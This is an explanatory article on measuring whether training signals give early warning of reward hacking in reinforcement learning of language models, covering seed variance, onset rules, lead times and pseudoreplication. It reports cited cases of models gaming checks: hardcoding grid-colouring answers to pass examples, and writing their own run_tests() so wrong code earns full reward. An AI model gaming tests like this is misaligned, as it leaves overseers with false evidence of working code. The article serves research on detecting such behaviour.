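# Seed variance and small-sample statistics in judging reinforcement learning training signals

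## What it means to say that a signal comes before reward hacking

Reward hacking happens when a model in reinforcement learning earns high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the intended task. It is often rare at first and becomes common as training continues, so researchers look for measurements that change earlier and could serve as warnings. The evidence for such a warning usually comes from a handful of training runs. Two runs of the same program can turn out very differently even if only their random numbers differ, so a warning that came before reward hacking in three out of three runs may have done so by luck.

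### Reinforcement learning and proxy rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scored attempts, called rollouts. The model's policy assigns a probability to each action it could take in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is the text it writes. A program gives each rollout a numerical score, the reward, and the training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside its neural network) to make high-scoring rollouts more likely. One round of sampling, scoring and adjusting is a training step. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that researchers save at some step so they can measure the model as it was then.

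Developers rarely reward the goal itself. For example, they want correct code, but they reward code that passes certain tests. The score from those tests is the proxy reward, and the score that a complete evaluation would give is often called the gold reward. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) trained models on programming exercises and deliberately left a gap between the two. In one setting, the prompt asked for the most minimal code that would pass the worked examples in the problem statement, and passing those examples was enough for full reward. One exercise was to count the ways to colour a grid. The code from one rollout returned 3 for a single cell, 6 for a one-by-two grid, 580986 for a five-by-five grid, and 0 for every other grid. It matched known answers but contained no method for counting colourings.

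To count hacks, researchers need cut-offs on both the proxy score and the gold score. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) counts a program as a hack when it passes at least 80% of the proxy tests but fewer than 10% of the gold tests. The hack rate at a training step is then the share of rollouts that meet this definition.

### Onset, alarm and lead time

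A seed is the number that starts the random number generators of a training run. It fixes the run's initial weights, data order or sampling, as far as the software allows. A run is one training from start to finish with one seed. The recipe is everything that stays the same while the seed varies: the starting model, the data, the reward, the algorithm and its settings.

The hack rate climbs gradually and noisily, so researchers need a rule, fixed in advance, for identifying the onset, the training step at which hacking begins in a run. Rules differ between papers. Deng and colleagues take the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. Beigi and colleagues take the first checkpoint at which the hack rate reaches 25 percent and stays there for two evaluations in a row. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines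 two smoothed measurements, the gap between proxy and clean reward and the amount of visible shortcut behaviour. For each of twelve pairs of thresholds, it finds the step at which both measurements pass their thresholds, then takes the most common step as the onset.

A signal is a quantity measured during training that someone proposes as a precursor of hacking. The alarm is the first step at which the signal crosses a threshold that the researchers fixed in advance. Lead time is the step at which hacking starts minus the alarm step in the same run.

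Suppose the signal crosses its threshold at step 90 and the hack rate first reaches 50 percent at step 140. Under a 50 percent onset rule, the lead time is 140 − 90 = 50 steps. If the signal had crossed its threshold at step 155, the lead time would be −15 steps, and the warning would have come too late to be useful. If the hack rate in the original run first reached 25 percent at step 125, a 25 percent rule would give a lead time of only 35 steps, so lead times from papers with different onset rules are not directly comparable. If the researchers had stopped the run at step 120, it would be what statisticians call a censored run, because they would know only that onset had not occurred by then, not when or whether it would have occurred later.

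Beigi and colleagues make a claim of this form. They show the model a fixed set of hacked programs and ask about each one. Their signal is the share of programs for which the model's answers show strong evidence that it can judge whether the program solves the task, predict whether the proxy tests will accept it, and explain the exploit. The signal passes 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking starts near step 164.

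### Where randomness enters a run

*Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone, 2018) lists five sources of randomness: the initial weights, the selection of data for each update, the actions sampled from the policy, the environment, and the arithmetic on the graphics processor (GPU).

Random initial weights matter most when a network is trained from scratch. A language model has already been trained at length before reinforcement learning begins, and its runs often start from the same weights. *WinDOM* (2026), which trained a small model to find items on a computer screen, used a byte-identical starting checkpoint across three seeds. The seeds changed only the random numbers used by the optimiser, the data sampler and the rollouts.

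Papers differ on whether data order belongs to the seed or the recipe. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the seed for the later training stage sets only the data shuffle and the sampler order. Deng and colleagues treat prompt order as part of the recipe, so two random orderings count as two recipes. Runs that share a data order have one fewer source of variation, so a reader comparing the spread between seeds in two papers should check what the seeds controlled.

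Chance in sampling matters for reward hacking because a model cannot learn to repeat an exploit it has never tried. Suppose that one rollout in a thousand contains the exploit at the start of training. With 256 rollouts per step, the default in *SimHack*, the chance of sampling it at least once in a given step is 1 − 0.999^256, or about 23 percent. One run may first sample the exploit in its first step and another only in its tenth. The difference then grows because the reward strengthens the exploit, which appears in more of the later rollouts and earns more reward. Nagarajan and colleagues describe the general form of this as a cascading effect, in which a small early difference changes what the agent experiences next and therefore what it learns next.

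The environment is whatever responds to the model's actions, and it can respond differently to the same action. Some versions of the Atari games that researchers use for testing repeat the player's previous move with probability 0.25 instead of carrying out the new one. A coding model's environment may be the machine that runs the tests, where a program close to its time limit can pass one run and fail the next.

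The last source of variation remains even when every seed is the same. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example: adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, but subtracting 10^20 from 10^20 and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The order may depend on which processor core finishes first, or on how many requests the server is handling together. The lab asked one model the same question 1,000 times, at a setting that always takes the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), and got 80 different texts, which were identical for the first 102 tokens.

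Such differences can grow during training. In *Beyond Model Capacity*, Lin, Yeh and Kao (2026) trained a stock-trading agent repeatedly with the same seed, code and device. The initial weights matched bit for bit, yet the final returns varied over most of the range seen across a hundred different seeds.

Engineers can remove much of this variation by accepting slower runs. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports two reinforcement learning runs of a language model with identical curves, after changes that slowed text generation by about 34 percent on average. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), the documentation of a widely used machine learning library, still does not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms. Exact repetition helps with debugging and with checking someone's record, but it does not answer the question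 about the signal, because it only reproduces the result of one seed. As Lin and colleagues point out, fixing the order of arithmetic does not reduce the spread across seeds.

### A few statistical terms

The runs that researchers have completed are a sample from the much larger population of runs that the same recipe could produce. If four runs have onset at steps 120, 140, 150 and 190, their mean onset is step 150. The standard deviation, which describes how far single runs typically lie from the mean, is about 29 steps. The standard error describes how far the sample mean is likely to lie from the population mean. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 29/√4, or about 15 steps. With sixteen runs of the same recipe, the standard deviation would probably stay near 29, because the runs would be no more alike, but the standard error would fall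 to about 7.

A confidence interval uses the standard error to give a range for the population value. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) calculates a 95 percent interval with the common formula, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the four runs, that gives 121 to 179. Two of the runs, at 120 and 190, lie outside it. This can happen because, as *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) stresses, a confidence interval around a mean concerns the mean and gives little information about how single runs vary. Predicting when hacking will start in the next run requires a wider range.

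The "95 percent" refers to the method's coverage, which is how often its intervals contain the true value across repeated samples. The formula with 1.96 reaches 95 percent coverage only in large samples. With four runs, and onset steps that follow a bell curve, its intervals contain the true mean about 86 percent of the time. Replacing 1.96 with 3.18, the value from Student's t distribution for four observations, restores 95 percent coverage and widens the interval to 103 to 197.

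A team deciding whether to trust a signal can accept a worthless one or reject a good one. Suppose the team trusts a signal only if its alarm came before onset in all of five runs. A worthless signal that comes first half the time by luck would pass with probability 0.5^5, about 3 percent, and passing it would be a false positive. A signal that truly comes first in 80 percent of runs would pass with probability 0.8^5, about 33 percent. This probability that a real effect passes is the test's power, and here it is so low that the team would reject a fairly good signal about two times out of three. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) analyzes how the number of seeds affects both kinds of error when researchers compare two algorithms.

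Resampling methods, such as the bootstrap, estimate uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed data and recomputing the statistic. These estimates can be misleading when there are few runs.

### Three readings of "the signal leads hacking"

The claim that a signal comes before reward hacking can describe completed runs, predict most future runs of the same recipe, or predict what will happen under other recipes. The same data may settle one of these versions and provide almost no evidence about another.

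Describing whether a signal came before reward hacking in a set of runs requires only the alarm step and the onset step for each run. The natural summary is the share led, the proportion of hacking runs in which the alarm came before onset. An average is a poor substitute because it can hide how often the signal came first. Suppose three runs have alarms at steps 40, 150 and 160 and onsets at steps 200, 140 and 150. The average alarm comes about 47 steps before the average onset, although the signal led in only one of the three runs. The 40-step lead in Beigi and colleagues comes from curves averaged over runs, so by itself it does not show in how many runs the signal came first.

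A team about to repeat a recipe needs to know whether the signal will come before reward hacking in future runs. For that prediction, the finished runs are a sample, and the number of runs limits how much anyone can conclude. Even five out of five is not conclusive, because a signal that comes first in only 60 percent of all runs would still do so in five out of five about 8 percent of the time.

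A team with a new model or reward needs the claim to hold across recipes, and running more seeds of an old recipe can't show that it does. The recipe greatly affects when hacking starts. Deng and colleagues found that prompt orders chosen with the help of their simulator delayed onset by 97 percent on average compared with four ordinary orders. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, exploits of tone and wording tended to appear early and self-praise later. An alarm that comes near step 90 under every recipe would come about 50 steps before hacking that starts at step 140, but about 30 steps after hacking that starts at step 60.

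Under this reading, the sample size is the number of recipes. The main evaluation in *SimHack* has eight recipes with ten runs each. If a signal leads in every run of six recipes and in no run of the other two, it leads in 60 of 80 runs, or 75 percent. Treating the 80 runs as independent gives a standard error of about 5 percentage points. But for predicting whether the signal would lead in a ninth recipe, the evidence is six successes in eight, with a standard error of about 15 points, and even a thousand more runs of the same eight recipes would not reduce it. The real uncertainty may be larger still, because researchers pick recipes by hand, often as variations on one that already worked, whereas seeds are close to a random draw. No standard error formula accounts for the recipes that nobody thought to try.

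## How far identical training runs differ

How many runs a team needs to support a claim about a training signal depends on how much runs of the same recipe differ. Researchers first measured these differences on simulated robots, and more recently on language models and on the onset of reward hacking. The differences are often large, but their size varies so much between recipes that a team cannot safely rely on a figure from another project.

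### Simulated robots, 2017 and 2018

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained an agent ten times on HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. They used TRPO (trust region policy optimization), an algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in one update, and changed only the seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves, which plot reward over training, within each group. The two averages looked as if they came from different algorithms. A t-test, which compares the gap between two group means with the scatter inside the groups, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016, even though the groups differed only in their seeds. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the groups do not really differ.

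That p-value is hard to interpret. Henderson and colleagues describe the test as an average over the whole training curve, which would explain why the p-value differs from the roughly 0.00002 that a single t-test on two groups of five would give for t = −9.09. An average of many p-values does not correspond to any particular probability. The points on a curve also provide overlapping evidence, because a run that is ahead at one point is usually still ahead at the next.

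The result also depends on how the team split the runs. Ten runs can form two groups of five in 126 ways, and about six of those splits would show a significant difference at the 5 percent level in a well-calibrated test. Someone who wanted a striking picture could choose one of those six. A random split has a 1/126 (0.8 percent) chance of being the most extreme one, which is five times the published p-value.

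The team report in their supplement that they divided the runs at random, and they show the same exercise for two algorithms on two tasks. So they probably did not search through the 126 splits, although they featured one of the four comparisons in the main text. If each comparison had a 5 percent chance of a false positive, at least one of the four would look significant about 19 percent of the time. The experiment shows that averages of five runs can mislead, but a single split isn't enough to estimate how often.

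Five runs was normal at the time. Henderson and colleagues list seven earlier papers. Five of them used between three and nine runs, and the other two reported only their best few runs, which hides the seeds that performed poorly.

The same paper also gives an early sign that seed variance depends on the algorithm. On Hopper, a task with a one-legged hopping robot, the team ran several algorithms with the same five seeds. The 95 percent interval for the mean reward was 2,854 to 3,076 with TRPO, but 607 to 2,370 with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient). Intervals from five runs are rough, but the second is about eight times as wide as the first.

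In 2018, Colas and colleagues gave a cleaner example of a false positive by comparing an implementation of DDPG with itself on HalfCheetah. They ran two groups of five seeds and scored each run by its average reward over the last 100 evaluation episodes. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances, gave p = 0.031, below the usual 5 percent threshold for calling one algorithm better.

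About one such comparison in twenty should go wrong this way, so the example is only an illustration. To estimate the actual rate, Colas and colleagues took 42 runs of one algorithm and repeatedly drew two random groups from them. With five runs per group, Welch's test found a difference somewhat more than 5 percent of the time, and a bootstrap test about 10 percent of the time. They suggest that Welch's test exceeded 5 percent because the scores seemed to cluster around two values instead of one. Clustering is a particular problem with few runs, because a small sample can easily miss one of the clusters.

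### Fine-tuned language models

Some fine-tuning runs differ less from one another than those of the robot agents, as one might expect, since fine-tuning starts from weights that already work. Others differ by enough to hide the effects researchers want to measure.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book based on training runs with one or a few GPUs, puts the standard deviation between seeds at about 0.05, or 5 percentage points. If scores are normally distributed with that standard deviation, two runs of the same recipe will differ by more than 5 points about 48 percent of the time. A team that runs an old recipe and a new one once each could easily mistake such a difference for progress.

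The figure is hard to check because the chapter on what Verma calls the variance budget does not give the number of runs behind it. It also did not hold throughout the project. When the model's weights were in a compressed 4-bit format, the standard deviation was about a third of that with the usual 16-bit format. Verma had earlier concluded that the 4-bit version matched the 16-bit version in quality, but withdrew that conclusion because it rested on one seed.

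In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) report the individual scores. They taught a model with about 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example texts. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. The seed determined the initial values of some of those matrices and the order of the data. Because this is not reinforcement learning, it bears on reward hacking only indirectly.

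Training runs with three different seeds scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a test of 1,000 questions, a range of 7.7 points and a standard deviation of 4.4. The team had spent weeks comparing training data and recipes using single runs, and every difference they had interpreted was smaller than 7.7 points. They report that one additional training run overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

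The overall score is a mean over mathematics, common sense and logic. The logic score fell from 56.2 with the first seed to 35.6 with the second. If the three parts count equally, that fall accounts for 6.9 of the 7.5 points the bad run lost overall.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos trace the swings in logic scores to a shift in how readily the model answers "unknown" instead of "true". In one case, changing the seed cut the share of true statements the model labeled true from 84.7 to 17.3 percent, while its results on false and undecidable statements stayed the same. The low-scoring run also left out the required final answer line on 41 percent of questions, compared with 10 and 3 percent in the other two runs.

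Other measurements varied little across the same three runs. The typical length of the reasoning was 132, 148 and 152 words, and all three models reasoned in Greek. The spread between seeds therefore depends on what is measured as well as on the training recipe. A proposed warning signal could be nearly identical in every run while the onset of hacking varies widely, or the reverse, so a team has to measure the spread of both.

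*WinDOM*, the study of a small model (about 2 billion parameters) that finds items on a computer screen, is a counterexample. The study ran a 1,000-step reinforcement learning stage with three seeds. The best and worst scores differed by 0.9 points on a test of 2,000 items, 0.6 points on one of 1,530, and 0.4 points, or two test items, on one of 510.

### Possible reasons for the gap

The starting checkpoint may explain part of the difference. Within each study, all runs started from the same pretrained weights, but the *WinDOM* runs also shared 100 steps of supervised training on the task, so their seeds could affect only the second stage. In the Greek study, the seeds affected the whole fine-tune. Repeating the *WinDOM* runs with a new seed for the first stage would show how much variation the shared checkpoint removed.

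The size of the test may also contribute to the differences between runs. For an accuracy near one half, Verma gives a 95 percent margin of about 16 points on 36 questions, 10 points on 100 and 3 points on 1,000. If a team scored each run on a small fresh set of questions, chance differences between the sets would look like differences between seeds. Verma's figure of 5 points may include some of this sampling error.

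Test size does not explain the contrast between the other two studies, though. In both, every run answered the same questions, and the model always chose its most probable next token, which removes chance from the answers. In the screen study, one checkpoint evaluated three times on different GPUs got exactly 278 of 510 items right each time. That study's spread between runs was also smallest on its smallest test, where noise from the test would have made it largest.

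A score near its maximum has little room to vary. This probably explains why the share of reasoning in Greek was the same in all three runs of the Greek study. The explanation does not fit *WinDOM*, whose best configuration scored about 55 percent on two of these tests and 76 percent on the third.

Chance is harder to rule out, because its likelihood depends on how scores are distributed. If they followed a bell curve with Verma's standard deviation of 5 points, three runs would fall within 0.9 points of each other less than 1 percent of the time, so the screen recipe would almost certainly be steadier. But Kirouane and Petrocheilos think their own scores fit a pattern of occasional failure better than a bell curve, with roughly one run in three landing about 8 points low. A recipe that failed that often would still produce three good runs in a row 30 percent of the time ((2/3)^3), and one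 that failed in a tenth of runs would do so 73 percent of the time. Three close scores are therefore good evidence that the ordinary scatter is small, but weak evidence that a recipe never fails.

Three runs give a poor estimate of the spread. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate a standard deviation of 4.4 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points.

### The onset of reward hacking

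A claim about an early warning concerns timing, and final scores contain little information about timing. The most direct evidence comes from Deng and colleagues' October 2026 dataset, which has 325 runs over 33 recipes and took about 9,000 hours of GPU time to collect. The runs used Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion or 4 billion parameters.

Most of the runs contained a different loophole from the one with minimal code. The prompt told the model that a function called run_tests() would check its solution, but did not show the function. The model could write its own run_tests(), and any program that passed either the real tests or the model's version earned full reward. So a model could earn full reward for a wrong solution by writing tests that accepted it. Onset again meant a hack rate of at least 50 percent.

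For each of the eight recipes in the main evaluation, all with the larger model, the team randomly split the ten runs into two groups of five and used one group's median onset to predict the other's. They did this 100 times and averaged the errors, so the result, unlike that of the TRPO experiment, does not depend on a single split.

| What distinguished the recipe | Average error of the five-run median |
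|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0.0% |
| Easiest problems first | 8.8% |
| Random problem order, first version | 16.9% |
| 64 rollouts per problem | 22.3% |
| Most often hacked problems first | 27.4% |
| Random problem order, second version | 27.9% |
| 32 rollouts per problem | 40.3% |
| Most often hacked problems last | 44.5% |

The average over the eight recipes is 23.5 percent. The zero in the first row is probably an artefact, since the team assigned the last training step to any run that never reached onset, which gives all such runs identical values. Without that recipe, the average is 26.9 percent.

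These errors are differences between two noisy medians. If both groups are equally noisy, a five-run median is closer to the true median by a factor of about √2, which reduces the error from 23.5 percent to about 17 percent. For a recipe with a typical onset at step 150, that is about 25 steps. Beigi and colleagues reported a lead time of about 40 steps, so an error of this size could matter a good deal when comparing an average alarm with an average onset.

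Single runs vary more than medians. An average error of 23.5 percent between two five-run medians corresponds to a standard deviation between runs of roughly 40 percent of the typical onset, or 60 steps for an onset at step 150. This conversion is rough because it assumes that onset steps follow a bell curve, which they may well not.

Five runs were too few even to rank the recipes reliably. When Deng and colleagues ranked the eight recipes by median onset in each group of five runs, the correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.67, where 1 would mean identical orders. These results come from one family of models on one kind of programming task, and other recipes may vary less or more between runs.

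### Why the timing of a rare exploit varies

Onset is likely to vary this much because training amplifies any exploit that appears, so luck has its greatest effect while the exploit is still rare.

The first source of luck is how long a run takes to first discover an exploit. The exploit in the earlier example appears in one rollout in a thousand, so 92 percent of runs would find it within ten steps of 256 rollouts each, and the wait would add little variation. If the exploit were ten times rarer, the chance of sampling it in a given step would be 1 − 0.9999^256, or 2.5 percent. Half of all runs would then find it within about 27 steps, the luckiest tenth within about 4, and the unluckiest tenth only after about 90.

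Suppose further that the first discovery raises the hack rate to one in a thousand, and that the rate then grows by 10 percent per step. It would take another ln(500)/ln(1.1), or about 65, steps to reach one half. Onset would then come at about step 69 in a lucky run, step 92 in a typical one and step 155 in an unlucky one, even though all three use the same recipe. The mean onset would be about step 105, well above the median, because the late runs lie much further from the middle than the early ones.

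| | Lucky run | Typical run | Unlucky run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps until first discovery | 4 | 27 | 90 |
| Steps of growth to a 50% hack rate | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Onset step | 69 | 92 | 155 |

Real growth would be less smooth. At a hack rate of one in a thousand, about three steps in four contain no hacks, so the reward cannot reinforce hacking in those steps. A run that samples several hacks early by chance gets ahead of the others. If early luck doubles one run's hack rate, and the rate grows by 10 percent per step, that run stays about 7 steps ahead, because ln(2)/ln(1.1) is about 7.3. With growth of 3 percent per step, the lead is about 23 steps.

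Chance matters much less later in training. Once a tenth of rollouts hack, a step with 256 rollouts contains about 26 hacks, give or take 5, so each step reinforces hacking by a similar amount in every run. Hacking then grows at similar rates across runs, but the runs that gained a lead in the early steps remain ahead.

The order of the training problems can increase the effect of a missed discovery. Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to their runs and found that hacking on some problems spreads the behaviour across the problem set more than hacking on others. Their main set has 992 problems, and the usual recipe trains on 16 of them per step with 16 rollouts each, so a full pass takes 62 steps. Suppose the model at first hacks one of the influential problems in 5 percent of rollouts. The probability that all 16 rollouts miss the exploit is then 0.95^16, or 44 percent. If training goes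 through the problems in a fixed order, a run that missed the exploit would not see that problem again for 62 steps.

The simulator offers some support for this account. It draws each rollout's outcome at random and then updates the probability of hacking by a fixed rule based on that outcome, so simulated runs of the same recipe differ only because of sampling luck. Deng and colleagues fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model, then used it to predict onset under the eight recipes for the larger one. Its median onsets were off by 11.3 percent on average, less than half the error of estimates from five real runs. Its estimates of the step by which a fifth of runs would have reached onset were only slightly better than those from five real runs. Neither comparison directly tests whether simulated runs vary as much as real ones, so other sources of variation may still contribute.

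## Choosing what to count, and counting runs instead of checkpoints

Runs of the same recipe can start hacking at very different steps, so showing that a signal appears before hacking requires a result from each run and a rule for combining those results. The right rule depends on how a team plans to use the signal. The sample size is always the number of runs, even if each run supplies hundreds of checkpoints or prompts. Two recent studies of early warnings report their evidence in checkpoints or prompts, which makes them harder to interpret than they look.

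### An example with twelve runs

Suppose a team trains one recipe with twelve seeds for 400 steps each. Onset is the first step at which half of the rollouts hack. The team chose the alarm threshold before training began. The table gives made-up results.

| Run | Alarm step | Onset step | Lead time (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 140 | 48 |
| 2 | 110 | 131 | 21 |
| 3 | 75 | 168 | 93 |
| 4 | 150 | 163 | 13 |
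| 5 | 101 | 176 | 75 |
| 6 | 130 | 124 | −6 |
| 7 | 88 | 122 | 34 |
| 8 | 120 | 181 | 61 |
| 9 | 95 | 137 | 42 |
| 10 | 140 | 169 | 29 |
| 11 | 210 | none by step 400 | none |
| 12 | none by step 400 | none by step 400 | none |

### Three quantities and the decisions they serve

The share led is the simplest summary. The alarm came before hacking began in nine of the ten runs that hacked, so the share led is 9 out of 10. It helps researchers decide whether a signal is worth studying at all. It ignores the size of the lead, so a warning one step before onset counts as much as one 90 steps before.

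An engineer who wants to stop a run before hacking takes hold needs more than one step of warning. Suppose training continues for 20 steps while someone reads a sample of rollouts and decides what to do. The signal then has to lead by at least 20 steps, which it did in 8 out of 10 hacking runs. If the review took 30 steps, the share would fall to 6 out of 10. The team should set the margin from its working schedule before seeing the table, because someone who chose it afterward might settle on 20 so that run 2, with a lead of 21, would pass.

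A team that has not yet designed its response needs the lead times themselves. The median lead is 38 steps, so a review that took 38 steps would finish in time in only about half of the hacking runs. A low percentile is safer for planning. For example, a review that took no longer than the 20th percentile of leads would finish in time in about 80 percent of those runs. Deng and colleagues similarly use the 20th percentile of onset as a cautious estimate of how long a recipe can train before hacking dominates. Their error measure penalizes overestimating that percentile four times as heavily as underestimating it by the same amount.

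With ten leads, the 20th percentile falls between the second and third smallest, which are 13 and 21 steps. Statistical packages pick different points in that gap, so a team should name its method in advance. The percentile and the share with a margin contain much the same information. The share estimates how often the signal gives a team the time it needs, while the percentile estimates how much time the team will have at a chosen level of reliability.

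Whichever summary a team chooses, it should first calculate the lead within each run. In the ten hacking runs, the median alarm is at step 105.5 and the median onset is at step 151.5. These medians are 46 steps apart, but the median lead is 38 steps.

### Runs that do not hack

An alarm that sounds at step 1 of every run would lead in all ten hacking runs, with a median lead of about 150 steps. It would beat the real signal on every quantity above while containing no information. A team therefore also needs to count how often the alarm sounds in runs without hacking. In the example, it sounded in one of two such runs, and two runs are far too few to estimate a false alarm rate.

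If the team used the last training step as run 11's onset, as Deng and colleagues do for runs that never hack, a false alarm would count as a lead of 190 steps, the longest in the table, and the mean lead would rise from 41 steps to about 55. Run 11 might have started hacking after step 400. This seems unlikely, since the longest lead in the other runs was 93 steps, but the team can only say that no hacking followed the alarm within 190 steps.

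How much an alarm should worry a team also depends on how common hacking is. In the example, ten alarms sounded before any hacking, and hacking followed nine of them. Suppose instead that only 10 of a recipe's 100 runs hack, and that the alarm sounds before the hacking in 9 of those and also sounds in 45 of the other 90. Hacking would then follow only 9 of those 54 alarms, or one in six.

Beigi and colleagues give a real example of a signal that stayed high with little hacking. They copied a model at about step 180, when around 40 percent of its rollouts were hacks, and continued training it on the complete tests instead of the flawed ones. The hack rate fell to 6 percent within 20 steps and later to 3 percent. The signal stayed near 0.73, about twice the 0.35 threshold they used to measure its lead. An alarm set at 0.35 would have stayed on even though the model rarely hacked.

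The signal was still informative in that experiment. After 80 steps on the complete tests, the team restored the flawed ones, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original training. The signal may therefore measure an ability to hack that the model keeps even when the reward no longer encourages it. Measuring that ability would be useful, but it is different from predicting that hacking is about to start.

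### Setting the rules before looking at the results

Within a single run, the measured onset can change a lot depending on the rule used to define it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* used a language model as the judge and gave it one bias at a time, such as a preference for certain phrases, with one training run for each combination of bias and dataset. Its twelve pairs of onset thresholds combine three levels of the gap between proxy and clean reward (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four levels of shortcut use among high-scoring answers (15, 20, 25 and 30 percent).

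In one run, the judge favoured a stock closing phrase in answers to health questions, and onset fell between steps 91 and 95 under all twelve pairs. In another, the judge favoured a particular layout, and onset ranged from step 301 to step 443 depending on the pair. An alarm at step 350 in the second run would be 49 steps late under one pair and 93 steps early under another. The layout shortcut spread slowly, taking about 140 steps to grow from 20 to 30 percent of answers, so a small change in threshold shifted the onset by many steps. Running more seeds would not remove this uncertainty, because it comes from the definition of onset.

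Alarm steps can also be uncertain within one run, especially if a language model decides when to raise the alarm. The same study applied several detectors repeatedly to four of its runs. The alarm step had a typical standard deviation of about 8 steps for an agent that chose which steps to inspect, and about 164 for a simpler monitor that read the model's reasoning at 16 evenly spaced steps. Averaging several readings of the same run makes its alarm step more precise but does not increase the number of runs. The study compared its detectors only on the six runs that hacked, so the comparison does not measure the false alarm rate on the two that did not.

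The study smooths each measurement by averaging it with those from the two steps before and the two steps after. This is harmless for onset, which researchers determine after the run ends. But an alarm smoothed this way would use measurements that do not exist yet when it has to sound.

A team that tries many signals or thresholds and keeps the best will often pick one that did well by luck. The worthless signal in the earlier example had about a 3 percent chance of leading in all five runs. With 20 unrelated signals of this kind, the chance that at least one leads in all five is about 47 percent. Twenty thresholds for the same signal would give results similar to one another, so the risk would be lower, but still above 3 percent. One solution is to choose the signal and threshold on a few pilot runs and leave those runs out of the final count.

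Training length also needs to be fixed in advance. If the team in the example had stopped every run at step 150, it would have seen only five runs hack, with the signal leading in four. The other seven would have seemed safe, and the alarms that had already sounded in five of them would have looked false. Those alarms were correct, because hacking started in all five runs by step 181. A team testing a signal should also let training continue after the alarm, or it will never find out whether the alarm was right.

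### How much many checkpoints from a few runs are worth

A single run can provide hundreds of measurements, but treating each as a separate piece of evidence is an error that statisticians call pseudoreplication. Lazic, Mellor and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication*, define it as having more data points than genuine replicates and treating every point as independent in the analysis. They report that it affects more than half of published experiments in some fields of biology.

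*The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) gives an example with two rats drawn from a population whose true mean is 50. Each rat is measured ten times. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives a 95 percent interval of 32.9 to 40.2 for the population mean and a p-value of 0.00000027 for the hypothesis that the mean is 50, so a researcher would confidently reject a true hypothesis. Averaging each rat's measurements first leaves only two numbers, and the interval becomes −46.3 to 119.4, with a p-value of 0.287. Measuring the same two rats more times would narrow the first interval without adding information about other rats.

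Checkpoints from one training run are like repeated measurements of one rat. How much information each extra checkpoint adds depends on the within-run correlation, r, which is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between runs. It ranges from 0, where two checkpoints from the same run are no more alike than two from different runs, to 1, where all checkpoints from a run give the same value. In the rat example, r is 0.83.

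Suppose a run has m checkpoints, each with variance σ², and any two of them have correlation r. The variance of their average is

σ²/m × [1 + (m − 1)r].

If the checkpoints were independent, the variance would be σ²/m. The part in brackets, which survey statisticians call the design effect, accounts for the variation each checkpoint shares with the other m − 1. Dividing the total number of checkpoints by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent checkpoints. For 200 checkpoints from five runs, m is 40. If r is 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.8 = 32.2, so the 200 checkpoints are equivalent to about 6 independent ones. A standard error that treats all 200 as independent would be too small by a factor of √32.2, or about 5.7.

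| Runs | Checkpoints per run | Total checkpoints | Design effect (r = 0.8) | Equivalent independent points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 160.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 40 | 200 | 32.2 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 800 | 4,000 | 640.2 | 6.2 |
| 25 | 8 | 200 | 6.6 | 30.3 |

Spreading the original 200 checkpoints over 25 runs instead of five gives about five times as much information, while saving twenty times as many checkpoints from the same five runs adds almost none.

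Even a modest correlation between measurements can inflate the false positive rate. Lazic describes a comparison between two groups of ten measurements with a correlation of 0.30 within each group. In this case, a test designed to give false positives 5 percent of the time would give them 37 percent of the time.

The formula is only a guide, because checkpoints close together in training are usually more alike than those far apart, and a handful of runs gives a poor estimate of r. It is safer to reduce each run to one number before doing any statistics, as Lazic does with each rat. Lead time is well suited to this because it compares two events in the same run, so anything that shifts both by the same number of steps cancels out.

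### The 200 checkpoints and the 40-step lead

Beigi and colleagues used 200 checkpoints from before onset to test whether their signal predicts hacking better than the current hack rate alone. They grouped the checkpoints by three levels of the signal and three levels of the current hack rate, then recorded the hack rate 20 steps later. Among checkpoints with a current hack rate below 5 percent, the later rate was 5 percent when the signal was low, 18 percent when it was intermediate and 37 percent when it was high. The later rate also rose with the signal at the other two levels of current hack rate.

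This is a sensible comparison, and the differences are large, but Beigi and colleagues do not say how many runs the 200 checkpoints came from. There were five runs if they saved a checkpoint every 4 steps up to step 160, and 25 if they saved one every 20 steps. With a within-run correlation of 0.8, the 200 checkpoints would be equivalent to about 6 independent points in the first case and about 30 in the second.

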